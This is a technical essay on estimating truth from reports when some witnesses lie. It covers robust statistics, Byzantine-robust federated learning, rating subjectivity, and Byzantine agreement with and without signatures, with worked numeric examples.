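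| Corrupt share | Chance picks the liars | Adversary picks the liars |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14σ (2.1 points) | 0.25σ (3.8 points) |
| 0.2 | 0.32σ (4.8 points) | 0.52σ (7.9 points) |
| 0.3 | 0.57σ (8.5 points) | 0.84σ (12.6 points) |
| 0.4 | 0.97σ (14.5 points) | 1.28σ (19.2 points) |

When a small share $\varepsilon$ of witnesses, chosen at random, is corrupt, the error is about $1.25\,\varepsilon\sigma$, so halving the number of liars halves the damage. Statisticians call this a floor of order $\varepsilon$. The error grows much faster as the share of liars approaches one half, and it is 31 points when 49% are liars.

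### Rare disasters look like lies

The floor is of order $\varepsilon$ here because normal ratings contain few extreme values. Suppose instead that witnesses report how much money they lost, and that 1% of them are liars. Buyers lose nothing with one seller. With another, 1% of buyers lose \$1,000 and the rest lose nothing, so the average loss is \$10. The liars can all invent \$1,000 losses for the first seller and report losses as often as honest buyers do for the second. Either way, 1% of the reports mention a \$1,000 loss, so any estimate of the average loss must be wrong by at least \$5 for one of the sellers. If reports were normal with the same standard deviation as the second seller's losses, about \$100, the floor would be about \$1.26.

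An adversary who controls a share $\varepsilon$ of the reports can generally imitate or hide honest experiences about $\sigma/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ from the average, which shifts the average by about $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ while keeping the variance plausible. Diakonikolas and Kane explain that the floor is therefore of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ when the asker knows only that the variance is bounded. Cutting the corrupt share from 1% to 0.01% lowers this floor by a factor of only 10, compared with 100 for normal ratings.

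De Juan and Mazuelas study the *median of means*, which suits such data. This rule divides the reports into random groups of equal size, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. There must be more than twice as many groups as liars, so that most groups contain no liar. With 1,000 reports and 10 liars, 25 groups of 40 would leave at least 15 groups without a liar. They prove that, with a suitable number of groups, the worst-case error has the best possible order, $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, when the share $\varepsilon$ of corrupt reports is at most 0.4.

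"Order" leaves out constant factors, which can matter to a buyer. In the two-seller example, at most 10 of the 25 group averages are above zero, so the rule returns a loss of \$0 for both sellers. For the second seller, that is wrong by \$10, twice the floor.

The rule is also not the best for every kind of data. If extreme honest reports are about as rare as under a normal distribution, but the distribution need not be symmetric, the rule's error can be of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. The trimmed mean does better, with an error of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$. With 1% liars, and ignoring constant factors, these errors are about 0.046 and 0.021 standard deviations. If honest reports are exactly normal, the plain median beats the trimmed mean. So an asker has to decide how honest reports are distributed before choosing a rule, and the contaminated reports may not help much with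 that decision.

A cap on ratings or claims limits the damage liars can do. The yes-or-no table gives the worst case for any scale from 0 to 1, because the midpoint rule works the same way for averages on that scale. The \$5 floor in the example is the yes-or-no floor for 1% liars multiplied by the largest possible loss. Lowering the cap would reduce the liars' influence, but it would also hide the size of real disasters.

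### Longer histories help where more witnesses do not

So far each witness has given a single report. Qiao and Valiant consider sources that each supply a batch of $k$ observations. Their example is millions of phone users whose typing could teach a program which word a misspelling stands for. Each user types too little for the program to learn from that user alone, and a few may be saboteurs. A buyer who has placed $k$ orders with the same seller is a similar source.

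An honest buyer who has placed one order can only report 0 or 1, and neither looks suspicious. After 100 orders from a seller with a success rate of 0.5, an honest buyer's own success rate is usually between 0.4 and 0.6. A liar who claims 0 out of 100 stands out, so liars who want to blend in have to stay close to the truth. If each buyer has placed $k$ orders, the honest success rates have a standard deviation of at most $0.5/\sqrt{k}$, so the distance liars can stray from the truth without standing out shrinks as $k$ grows. Adding more witnesses with one order each doesn't reduce that distance.

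When 20% of witnesses are liars picked at random, the floor is 12.5 percentage points with one order each. For longer histories, the normal formula approximates the floor well when the true rate is near 0.5, giving about 3.2 points with 25 orders per witness, 1.6 with 100 and 0.8 with 400. The median of the witnesses' own success rates roughly achieves these figures.

Qiao and Valiant prove that the best possible error is of order $\varepsilon/\sqrt{k}$, even with infinitely many sources. For a success rate, their lower bound is $\varepsilon/(2\sqrt{2k})$. Their estimation rule, which achieves this order, counts how many witnesses report each number of successes from 0 to $k$, then searches for a success rate that would produce nearly the same counts. They guarantee an error of at most about $60\varepsilon/\sqrt{k}$, and only for corrupt shares below 1/900. This guarantee is roughly 170 times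 the lower bound, so the proofs establish how the error shrinks with $k$ but only loosely bound its size.

For reports with $n$ categories, their rule makes a separate estimate for each of the $2^n$ groups of categories. This is easy for five-star ratings, which have 32 groups, but impractical when each category is a word in a vocabulary. *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2019) gives a method whose running time grows much more slowly with the number of categories but which is slightly less accurate.

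An asker should, it seems, listen only to witnesses with long histories if the platform checks purchases. Without such checks, liars can invent 100 orders as easily as one. If 10% of all witnesses are liars but 40% of those who claim 100 orders are, consulting only those who claim 100 orders lowers the floor from 5.6 points to about 4.8, which is hardly worth the effort. The benefit also depends on honest buyers all facing the same success rate. If the seller treats some better than others, part of the error remains however long their histories are.

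### Reputations with many attributes

Many systems rate sellers on several attributes, such as speed, packaging and accuracy of description. The obvious way to combine the ratings is to take the median of each attribute separately, which is called the *coordinate-wise median*. Suppose honest ratings of 100 attributes vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a fraction $\varepsilon=0.1$ of the witnesses lie. Each median can then be wrong by 0.14. If all of them are wrong by that much, the distance between the estimated reputation and the true one is $0.14\times\sqrt{100}=1.4$. With $d$ attributes, the coordinate-wise median can have an error of order $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, whereas the best possible error stays of order $\varepsilon$ for any number of attributes.

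This makes no difference to a buyer who cares about only one attribute. But if a buyer wants the average of all 100, averaging the coordinate-wise medians can give a result that is 0.14 too high. If the asker instead averages each witness's 100 ratings first, the honest averages have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the median across all witnesses is wrong by at most 0.014. However, buyers weigh attributes differently, so a published reputation should be accurate for every weighting. The *Tukey median* achieves this for normally distributed ratings by taking all the weightings into account together, but computing it is NP-hard in general.

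Removing suspicious witnesses one at a time doesn't work either. With 100 attributes, a typical honest witness's ratings are at a distance of about 10 from the true values. A liar who rates every attribute 1 too high is also at a distance of 10, and no single rating looks odd. If 10% of the witnesses do this, the mean of every attribute rises by 0.1, which moves the estimate by a distance of 1.

The liars have one thing in common, which is that they all push in the same direction. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, use this to find them with a *spectral filter*. In its simplest form, the asker knows that honest ratings are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1:

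1. Discard ratings so extreme that no honest witness would plausibly give them.
2. Compute the mean of the remaining reports and their covariance matrix, which records how ratings of different attributes vary together.
3. Find the weighting of the attributes for which the witnesses' weighted scores vary most. This is the top eigenvector of the matrix, and a computer can find it quickly.
4. If that variance is close to the honest value of 1, stop and return the mean.
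5. Otherwise, compute each witness's score under that weighting, discard witnesses whose scores are too far out, and go back to step 2.

In the example, the filter finds the weighting that treats all the attributes equally. Under this weighting, honest scores have a standard deviation of 1, while the liars' scores are all 10 above the true value. The combined variance is 9.9 instead of 1, so the filter removes the liars even though none of their individual ratings looked suspicious.

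Stopping at step 4 is safe because liars cannot move the mean far without raising the variance. To shift the mean by $\delta$ in some direction, a share $\varepsilon$ of the reports must be about $\delta/\varepsilon$ from the honest mean on average, which adds about $\varepsilon(\delta/\varepsilon)^2=\delta^2/\varepsilon$ to the variance. If the variance is close to what honest reports would produce, $\delta$ must be small. Diakonikolas and colleagues use this to keep the error close to order $\varepsilon$, whatever the number of attributes. The filter's final mean may still include some liars' reports, but they have little effect on it.

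The simple filter depends heavily on knowing how honest ratings vary. A happy customer may give high marks for everything, which would make honest ratings of different attributes rise and fall together. The filter would then wrongly flag the happiest and unhappiest customers as liars. Diakonikolas and colleagues also have a version that estimates the correlations for normally distributed ratings, but it needs about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ reports. For 100 attributes and 10% liars, that is a million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Most shops collect ratings on only a handful of attributes. With four, the coordinate-wise median loses at most a factor of two in accuracy, so it is probably the better choice because it is simpler.

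### When honest witnesses are wrong together

The floors above concern estimates and assume that honest witnesses' errors are independent. *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2025) studies decisions without that assumption. In the terms used here, a target is either good or bad, and each honest witness has evidence that points to one or the other. All the honest witnesses are equally reliable, but their mistakes may be correlated in any way, and the asker doesn't know how. For example, they might all have relied on the same faulty test. The liars are Byzantine, and they know the truth and everyone's reports.

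The asker gives a number from 0 (certainly bad) to 1 (certainly good), and its *loss* is the distance from the correct answer. Guo and Kong judge a rule by its *regret*, which is its expected loss minus that of an ideal asker. The ideal asker knows how the mistakes are correlated and sees only the honest reports. Guo and Kong look for the rule with the smallest worst-case regret. Loss alone would be a poor measure, because no rule does well when the honest witnesses know nothing.

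If the liars' share is not too large, the best rule is the trimmed mean that drops the $f$ lowest and $f$ highest reports, where $f$ is the number of liars. With ten witnesses, two liars and seven reports of "good", it drops two reports from each side and returns 5/6. If $e$ is the probability that a single honest witness is wrong, the worst-case regret is

$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,e.$$

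The number of witnesses does not appear in this formula, and a worst case with ten witnesses shows why. Suppose good and bad targets are equally common, two witnesses lie, and the other eight are each right 80% of the time. When the target is good, either all eight honest witnesses praise it (with probability 0.733) or only two do. When it is bad, either none of them praises it (again 0.733) or six do. The two liars praise bad targets and condemn good ones, so the asker sees either eight or two witnesses praising the target in both cases. The asker's best guess is wrong 26.7% of the time, compared with 20% for relying on a single honest witness. The ideal asker, who sees only the honest reports, is never wrong.

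This pattern is contrived. If the honest witnesses made their mistakes independently and both liars always voted for the wrong answer, a majority vote, with ties broken by a coin toss, would be wrong only about 13% of the time. With 100 witnesses in the same proportions, the vote would almost never be wrong.

The tolerable share of liars is also usually below one half. When good and bad targets are equally common and honest witnesses are right about each 80% of the time, the worst-case regret reaches 0.5 at 37.5% liars. Always giving the same answer does equally well at that point, and Guo and Kong find that it is optimal beyond it. The limit falls to one sixth if honest witnesses are right only 60% of the time, and it reaches one half only if they are always right.

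The best rule changes if the loss is the squared distance, which punishes confident mistakes more heavily. In the example with 20% liars, its answers always stay between 0.267 and 0.733. To use this rule, the asker must know how common good targets are and how reliable honest witnesses are. Without any of that information, the best rule under squared loss is to answer 0.5 every time, even if nobody lies. More recently, *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) proves that even without liars, no rule for combining forecasts can guarantee a regret below about 0.023 if the asker doesn't know what values the outcome can take.

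Guo and Kong tested their rules on 100 image classifiers, which played the honest witnesses. They trained each on a random 20,000 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, and asked whether an image belonged to a given class, such as cats. They added liars that either contradicted the honest majority or answered at random. Under squared loss, their rule had lower regret than majority voting or averaging when the liars contradicted the majority, but majority voting came close. Plain averaging did better when a few liars answered at random. Majority voting and a randomised version of the trimmed mean were both about 96% accurate. A simple majority was usually enough because the classifiers were right roughly 85 to 90% of the time and their mistakes did not follow the worst-case pattern.

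## What happens when honest witnesses disagree?

A seller fills 90% of orders from some buyers and 30% from others, perhaps because it neglects distant buyers. An asker consults 100 witnesses with long order histories. Of these, 45 are honest and report 0.9, 30 are honest and report 0.3, and 25 are liars who also report 0.3.

The honest witnesses' average is 0.66. But the asker would receive the same reports if the liars were 25 of the witnesses who report 0.9. There would then be 20 honest witnesses at 0.9 and 55 at 0.3, with an average of 0.46. No rule can distinguish the two cases, so every estimate is wrong by at least 0.10 in one of them.

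If the honest witnesses had all reported the same rate, the median would have been exactly right despite the 25 liars. Here the median is 0.3, which is off by 0.36 if the true rate is 0.66 and by 0.16 if it is 0.46. The plain average is 0.57, very close to the best possible estimate of 0.56, but this is partly luck, because the average would have been 0.495 if the liars had reported 0.

Longer order histories would not help, because the seller really does treat the two groups differently. Real differences between honest witnesses' experiences are called *heterogeneity*.

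### Reports from machines with different data

Researchers have measured the effect of heterogeneity most thoroughly in *federated learning*, where many machines, such as phones or hospital computers, train one model together without sharing their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to these machines, called clients. Each client computes a *gradient*, a list of numbers showing how a change in each of the model's parameters would affect its error on that client's data. The server then combines the gradients and adjusts the model slightly. The clients correspond to witnesses, their gradients to reports, and the server to an asker whose task is to estimate the honest clients' average gradient.

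The server can replace the plain average with the coordinate-wise median, or with a trimmed mean of each number in the list. Other rules treat each gradient as a whole. The *geometric median* is the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients. *Krum* adds up the squared distances from each gradient to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbors and returns the gradient with the smallest total.

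Krum and the two medians are meant to find a typical report, but there may not be one when clients have different data. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives an example in which all clients are honest, about half report 1, and the others report −1. The average is close to 0, but all three rules return 1 or −1.

Liars can exploit this with the *mimic attack*, in which they all pick one honest client and send whatever it sends. No filter can distinguish the copies from the original. The liars who reported 0.3 in the opening example did much the same thing.

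Karimireddy and colleagues tested the attack on a small neural network trained by 20 honest clients and 5 liars to recognise handwritten digits. When each honest client had only some of the digits, Krum's accuracy was 37%, while plain averaging reached 93%. When the clients all had similar data, every rule scored at least 90%. Plain averaging does well here because a copied report is never extreme, but it would fail against a single liar who sent enormous numbers.

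### Making honest reports more alike

Their remedy is *bucketing*, which extends the median of means to other robust rules. The server shuffles the gradients, averages them in small groups and applies the chosen rule to the averages. In the opening example, random pairs would give about 10 averages of 0.9, 25 of 0.6 and 15 of 0.3. The median of these averages is 0.6, which is off by 0.06 or 0.14, while the plain median is off by 0.36 or 0.16.

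The table gives percentage accuracy on the digits when clients had different data. Bucketing used groups of two. *Centred clipping* starts from a guess and moves it towards each report, but limits how far any one report can move it.

| Rule | No liars | No liars, bucketing | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
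| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

Centred clipping hardly needs the help, but the server has to set a limit on how far each report can move the estimate, and the right limit depends on how much honest reports vary.

Bucketing lets one liar spoil a whole group's average, so with groups of $s$, the share of spoiled averages can be $s$ times the share of liars. In the opening example, 25 liars could spoil 25 of the 50 pairs, which is enough to break the median. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) points out that an unlucky shuffle can also put similar clients together, so bucketing cannot guarantee any reduction in heterogeneity, even without liars.

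*Nearest-neighbour mixing* avoids the shuffle. It replaces each report with the average of the $n-f$ reports closest to it, counting the report itself. In the opening example, $n-f$ is 75, so each 0.9 becomes the average of 45 reports of 0.9 and 30 of 0.3, which is 0.66, and each 0.3 becomes 0.46. These are the two possible truths, so any rule that returns a value between them is wrong by at most 0.20. In the experiments in *Fixing by Mixing*, mixing consistently estimated the honest average more accurately than bucketing.

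Neither method can get below the floor of 0.10. A client that sends a strange gradient may be lying, or it may have unusual data that the model ought to learn from, and the server can't tell which. Let $\zeta^2$ be an upper bound on the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that for any training method, however long it runs, there are problems on which the honest clients' average gradient at the final model has a squared length of at least order $\varepsilon\zeta^2$. At a perfect model, that gradient would be zero.

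### Breakdown below one half

The fixed limit $\zeta^2$ is unrealistic even for simple problems. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two honest clients and a model with one parameter, $\theta$. One client's gradient is $\theta$ and the other's is always 0. Both gradients are $\theta/2$ from their average, so the average squared distance is $\theta^2/4$, which grows without limit as $\theta$ does.

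They instead use a condition called *$(G,B)$-gradient dissimilarity*. Let $H$ be the set of honest clients, $g_i(\theta)$ the gradient of client $i$, and $\bar g(\theta)$ the honest average. For every $\theta$,

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\|g_i(\theta)-\bar g(\theta)\|^2\;\le\;G^2+B^2\,\|\bar g(\theta)\|^2.$$

The honest clients' disagreement can therefore be as large as a constant plus a multiple of the squared length of their average gradient. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026) explain that $G$ reflects how far apart the clients' ideal models are, and $B$ how much their gradients differ in scale. In the two-client example, the average gradient is $\theta/2$, so the condition holds with $G=0$ and $B=1$.

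Allouah and colleagues prove that if $G$ is above zero, no training method can guarantee any finite error once the corrupt share reaches

$$\frac{1}{2+B^2}.$$

This is one half when $B^2=0$, one third when $B^2=1$ and one quarter when $B^2=2$.

The proof is another indistinguishability argument. A client's *loss* is its error as a function of $\theta$, and its gradient is the slope of that function. Suppose that 34 of 100 clients have losses that are lowest at a distant point $z$ and rise steeply around it. Another 34 have losses that are lowest at 0 and rise just as steeply, and the remaining 32 have nearly flat losses that are also lowest at 0. If the steep clients at 0 are the liars, the honest clients' average loss is lowest close to $z$, because the flat losses hardly affect it. If the clients at $z$ are the liars, that average is lowest at 0. The server receives the same gradients in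 both cases, so it cannot tell which minimum is correct. About two thirds of the clients are honest, but this majority doesn't help because half of the clients with much effect on the average are liars.

The formula comes from how much the honest gradients differ in scale. When $f$ honest clients have steep losses and the other $n-2f$ have almost flat ones, the condition requires a $B^2$ of about $(n-2f)/f$, which is 32/34 here. The construction is possible when the permitted $B^2$ is at least this large, which rearranges to $f/n \ge 1/(2+B^2)$.

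Below the breakdown point, liars can still force the honest clients' average loss to exceed its minimum by at least

$$\frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\cdot G^2,$$

where $\mu$ measures how sharply that average loss curves. The middle factor shows how quickly the damage grows near the breakdown point:

| $B^2$ | Breakdown point | 10% liars | 20% liars | 24% liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
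| 1 | 1/3 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 6.00 |

For the matching guarantee, they give each aggregation rule a *robustness coefficient* $\kappa$. The squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average is never more than $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest reports, whichever $n-f$ clients are honest. If $\kappa B^2<1$, training with that rule eventually brings the excess loss down to at most

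$$\frac{\kappa G^2}{2\mu(1-\kappa B^2)}.$$

The smallest possible $\kappa$ is $f/(n-2f)$. A rule with this coefficient would work up to the breakdown point, with an error at most four times the lower bound. Allouah and colleagues know of no rule that achieves it exactly. Nearest-neighbour mixing brings several rules to within a constant factor of it. Their error is then of the best possible order, but their breakdown point is lower.

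In one experiment, ten honest clients, each with examples of only one digit, trained a simple digit classifier alongside one to nine liars who reversed the sign of their gradients. The server used mixing followed by the trimmed mean, Krum, the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median. All four combinations failed once more than a quarter of the clients were liars. The theorem would predict this for $B^2=2$, but the result is only weak evidence for the formula, because a better rule might have tolerated more liars and $B$ is hard to measure, since the condition must hold for every possible model.

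The formula also describes the worst problem with a given $G$ and $B$, so an ordinary problem may tolerate more liars. In another experiment, seven honest clients had one data point each. Mixing combined with the trimmed mean successfully trained a regression model despite three liars, under four attacks.

### Does more data restore the one-half limit?

*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) still gives $1/(2+B^2)$ as an upper limit on the breakdown point. But researchers have started to ask where $G$ and $B$ come from and when $B$ is small.

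*On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) calculates the disagreement between honest clients from a statistical model of their data. For linear regression, it finds that $B^2$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the number of fresh examples each client uses per round. With enough examples, training can therefore withstand any share of corrupt clients below one half.

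This does not contradict Allouah and colleagues. The new result assumes that every honest client's inputs have the same standardised spread. All the losses are then equally steep, which rules out the mixture of steep and flat losses used in the proof. Relying on that assumption would be risky where clients differ in more than their answers. More data does not remove $G$ either. If the clients' true models differ, Toso and colleagues' bound keeps an error term proportional to $\kappa$ however much data the clients collect.

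Ruan and colleagues study the more usual case in which each client computes its gradient from a small random sample of its data, which adds noise. They prove that standard robust training methods cannot avoid an error of order $\kappa G^2/(1-\kappa B^2)$. Noise with variance $\sigma^2$ adds a second error of order $\kappa\sigma^2/(1-\kappa B^2)$, which disappears if each client sends a running average of its recent gradients. As with long order histories, averaging over time removes chance variation but not real differences.

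*Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) assumes a limit on the disagreement only at the starting model, not at every possible model. Some such limit always exists, so the assumption always holds, but a larger limit gives a weaker guarantee.

Karimireddy and colleagues show that the error can also vanish if the model is flexible enough to fit all the honest clients' data at once, so that $G=0$. Training can then reach the best model, provided the share of liars is small enough. As training goes on, the honest gradients all shrink towards zero, so the liars have less and less variation to hide in.

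### From gradients back to ratings

The part of the theory that depends on $G$ carries over to ratings. Let $x_i$ be witness $i$'s rating, and let the loss be $\tfrac12(\theta-x_i)^2$, which makes the best $\theta$ the average honest rating. The gradient is $\theta-x_i$, so the difference between two witnesses' gradients is the same for every $\theta$. Therefore $B=0$, and $G$ is the standard deviation of the honest ratings. The breakdown point remains one half, but for a given $G$ the liars can force an error of up to at least

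$$\frac{G}{2}\sqrt{\frac{f}{n-2f}}.$$

In the opening example, the honest ratings have a standard deviation of 0.294, and the formula gives 0.104. The actual floor was 0.10, so that example is close to the worst case for honest ratings with this spread.

The lower breakdown point depends on differences in scale, which ordinary ratings don't have. But a system that weights witnesses by how much they have bought reintroduces those differences. Suppose 68 witnesses claim 1,000 orders each, with 34 reporting a success rate of 1 and 34 reporting 0, and another 32 witnesses with one order each also report 0. If the 34 large buyers reporting 0 are lying, the honest success rate per order is 0.999. If the 34 reporting 1 are lying, it is 0. An asker can't do better than guess 0.5, although only 34% of the witnesses lie. Equal weights would avoid this, but they would measure the average buyer's experience,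 not the success rate per order.

Real liars may also have less freedom than those in the federated results, because a rating form accepts only a few values, while a false gradient can contain any numbers. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) finds that liars who can send anything do more harm to a model's performance on new data than liars who can only falsify their training data. False ratings seem closer to falsified data, so guarantees for arbitrary gradients are probably pessimistic for ratings.

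Some differences between honest witnesses disappear if the asker requests more detail. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) reweights the examples in each category, such as pictures of a particular digit, so that differences in the mix of categories stop mattering. The honest clients' gradients then converge toward one another as the clients collect more data.

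A similar method could work for sellers. Suppose a seller delivers every small parcel but only 20% of large ones. Buyers whose orders are seven-eighths small parcels see a success rate of 0.9, and buyers whose orders are one-eighth small parcels see 0.3. These are the two rates in the opening example. If witnesses report on small and large parcels separately, the honest ones all agree, and the median is right for both sizes as long as most witnesses for each size are honest. This works only if the asker knows that parcel size matters.

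Even with no liars, a single average may not be what buyers need, because 0.66 is a poor prediction for a buyer who will get either 0.9 or 0.3.

### Honest witnesses with different tastes

Witnesses can also disagree because they judge the same service differently. One honest guest may give a noisy but spotless hotel one star, while another gives it five. *Information Theoretical Analysis of Unfair Rating Attacks under Subjectivity*, by Wang, Muller and colleagues, examines whether such differences make lying more effective.

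They consider one rating from a witness who is honest with probability $p$, and measure how many bits of information it gives about the verdict the asker would reach from the same facts. If it gives none, the rating is useless, and so are any number of independent ratings from witnesses of the same kind.

When honest ratings are objective and there are $n$ equally likely verdicts, liars can make a rating useless exactly when the honest fraction $p$ is at most $1/n$. With three verdicts, they can do this only if no more than a third of witnesses are honest. This is compatible with the one-half limit, because a rating can be informative without identifying the true verdict. If 40% of witnesses are honest, the liars can give two verdicts 40% support each, but not all three, so the asker can rule out at least one.

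Subjectivity raises this threshold. The next table shows an example from Wang and colleagues with three possible ratings, here called poor, fair and good. Each row shows how often honest witnesses give each rating when the asker would give the one on the left.

| Asker's own verdict | Rated poor | Rated fair | Rated good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Fair | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
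| Good | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| *Highest in column* | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Liars can make a rating useless when $p$, the share of honest witnesses, is at most 1 divided by the sum of the column maxima, which here is $1/1.8$, or 0.556. At that threshold, they can choose their ratings so that the combined ratings are always 38.9% "poor", 22.2% "fair" and 38.9% "good", whatever the target's quality. This takes 44% liars, compared with 67% when honest ratings are objective.

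The same formula applies to a yes-or-no verdict. If honest witnesses share the asker's view 80% of the time, the ratings become useless once 37.5% of witnesses are liars. Guo and Kong's analysis gave the same limit for honest witnesses who are right 80% of the time, so honest mistakes help liars as much as honest differences of taste do.

Disagreement among honest witnesses also lets liars do more damage when they are too few to remove all the information. Wang and colleagues define an ordering of subjectivity and prove that, for any attack on a less subjective system, some attack on a more subjective one leaves the asker with no more information than the first attack does. In one example, half the witnesses are honest, their ratings are nearly objective, and the liars always give the highest rating. Each rating provides 0.478 bits. When honest ratings instead follow the table above, one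 attack cuts this to 0.293 bits.

A system can ask for separate ratings of cleanliness, location and so on, so that witnesses who care about different features no longer give conflicting overall scores. But they may still have different standards for each feature, and Wang and colleagues find that separate ratings can leave a system no more robust, or even less so.

Grouping witnesses by their past behaviour works better. An asker who knows how each group tends to rate can interpret its ratings accordingly, and Wang and colleagues prove that this never reduces the expected amount of information. They advise against discarding a group that looks dishonest unless its ratings are useless, because even a group with many liars may provide some information.

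However, liars can take over small groups more easily. Suppose the asker in the opening example keeps separate scores for nearby and distant buyers, and all 25 liars claim to live far away. The 30 honest distant buyers still outnumber them, so the median for that group is correct. If there were only 20 honest distant buyers, the liars could set that group's score to anything, even though they make up only about a quarter of all the witnesses.

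## Why do agreement protocols need more than two thirds honest, and do language-model agents obey the same limits?

So far, one asker has read all the reports and decided alone, but sometimes several askers need to reach the same verdict. Suppose a group of shops wants to order jointly from a supplier that only ships in bulk. If some shops order and others pull out, the order falls through and the shops that paid lose their deposits, so the shops all need to make the same decision, whatever it is.

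Reaching the same verdict and reaching a true one are separate goals. Shops that reject every supplier always agree but learn nothing, while fairly accurate estimates can still lead shops to disagree about a supplier close to their threshold. Protocols for *Byzantine agreement* guarantee the same verdict, but with unsigned messages they need more than two thirds of the parties to be honest, because a witness can tell two askers different things.

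### One witness and two askers

Suppose there are three shops, and only shop A has dealt with the supplier. A is the witness, and B and C are the askers. In these terms, Lamport and colleagues set two conditions:

1. All honest askers record the same report from A.
2. If A is honest, they record what A told them.

One of the three shops may be a liar. B and C can tell each other what A said, but the messages are unsigned, so neither can prove it.

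Suppose A honestly tells both B and C "good", but C lies and tells B that A said "bad". By the second condition, B must record "good". Now suppose instead that A is the liar and says "good" to B and "bad" to C. C honestly tells B that A said "bad". B has received the same messages as before, so it must record "good" again. The same argument with B and C swapped shows that C must record "bad". B and C are both honest shops but have different records, which breaks the first condition. Further discussion doesn't help if the liar keeps repeating the same claims.

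Lamport and colleagues warn readers to distrust informal arguments like this one, because they have seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. They cite a rigorous proof from an earlier paper.

The result extends to larger groups. Suppose some protocol let nine parties reach agreement despite three liars. Each of the three shops could then run three of the nine parties' programs. One lying shop would control only three programs, which the protocol can withstand, so the three shops could reach agreement despite one liar. That is impossible, so no such protocol exists. In general, withstanding $f$ liars takes at least $3f+1$ parties.

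Adding a third asker, D, makes four parties, which is enough to tolerate one liar. Shop A sends its report to B, C and D, and each of them tells the other two what it heard. Each asker then has three versions of the report and records the majority version, or an agreed default if there is no majority. If A is honest and D lies, B and C each have two true versions and one false one, so both record the true one. If A is the liar, the askers are all honest and end up with the same three versions, so they all record the same result.

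With more liars, the askers also have to check what others claim to have heard, which multiplies the number of messages. By my count of the steps in Lamport and colleagues' method, ten parties need 3,609 messages to share one report if three may be liars.

Once every party has the same list of reports, they can all reach the same verdict by applying the same rule. Lamport and colleagues argue that a few traitors can change the outcome of a majority vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly split, in which case neither plan is bad. That is reasonable for a choice between plans, but a supplier has a real success rate, so one of the verdicts may be wrong even when the honest shops are almost evenly split.

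Most online marketplaces avoid conflicting messages because everyone reads the same review page. The two-thirds requirement matters when agents question witnesses directly or when buyers can't trust whoever runs the page.

### Signatures

A *digital signature* is a code attached to a message that anyone can check but only the signer can produce. If A signs "good" for B and "bad" for C, then B and C can exchange the signed messages, see that A contradicted itself, and ignore A. If A is honest, C can't pretend that A said "bad", because C can't produce A's signature. Three shops can therefore withstand one liar.

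Several liars could hold back a second signed statement and show it to B in the last round, when B has no time to pass it on. *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement* (Dolev and Strong, 1982) solves this by requiring everyone who passes on a statement to add a signature. An asker accepts a statement in round $k$ only if it carries $k$ different signatures. The protocol runs for $f+1$ rounds, so a statement accepted in the last round carries $f+1$ signatures. At least one of these belongs to an honest party, which has already sent the statement to everyone else.

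Nobody needs to pass on more than two statements from the same witness, because two conflicting statements prove that the witness lied. The number of messages is therefore of order $n^2$. Dolev and Strong also prove that $f$ rounds are not enough in the worst case, even if the liars' only fault is failing to pass messages on.

Under a theorem that Dolev and Strong published in 1983, agreement is possible with any number of liars below $n$, the total number of participants (Decentralized Thoughts, 2019). The theorem assumes that messages arrive on time and that everyone knows everyone else's public key, the code used to check a signature. Lindell, Lysyanskaya and Rabin explain in *On the Composition of Authenticated Byzantine Agreement* that the two-thirds requirement applies in the standard model, which has no such system of keys.

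*Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds* gives $f$ liars among $2f+1$ parties as the best possible result, even with signatures. This is compatible with Dolev and Strong's result because the goals differ. Dolev and Strong's protocol shares one sender's report. In the paper's problem, every party starts with an opinion, and if all the honest parties start with the same one, they must also end with it. The one-half limit on truth applies to that goal. The paper also shows that randomness can save time, since its protocols take 10 or 16 rounds on average, depending on the adversary, regardless of the number of parties.

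Signatures can't make a report true. Suppose eight of ten shops lie and sign the same false praise for a bad supplier. The two honest shops will agree on a list of ten reports, eight of which are false. If they follow the majority, they will both order from the bad supplier.

### Catching contradictions afterwards

Letting contradictions happen and exposing them later often takes fewer resources than preventing them. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel's *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection* describes PeerReview, a system that does this. Each party keeps a log of the messages it sends and receives. A *hash*, a short code computed from the whole log, changes if anyone alters an earlier entry. Every message carries a signed copy of the sender's current hash, so the sender can't later rewrite its log without being detected.

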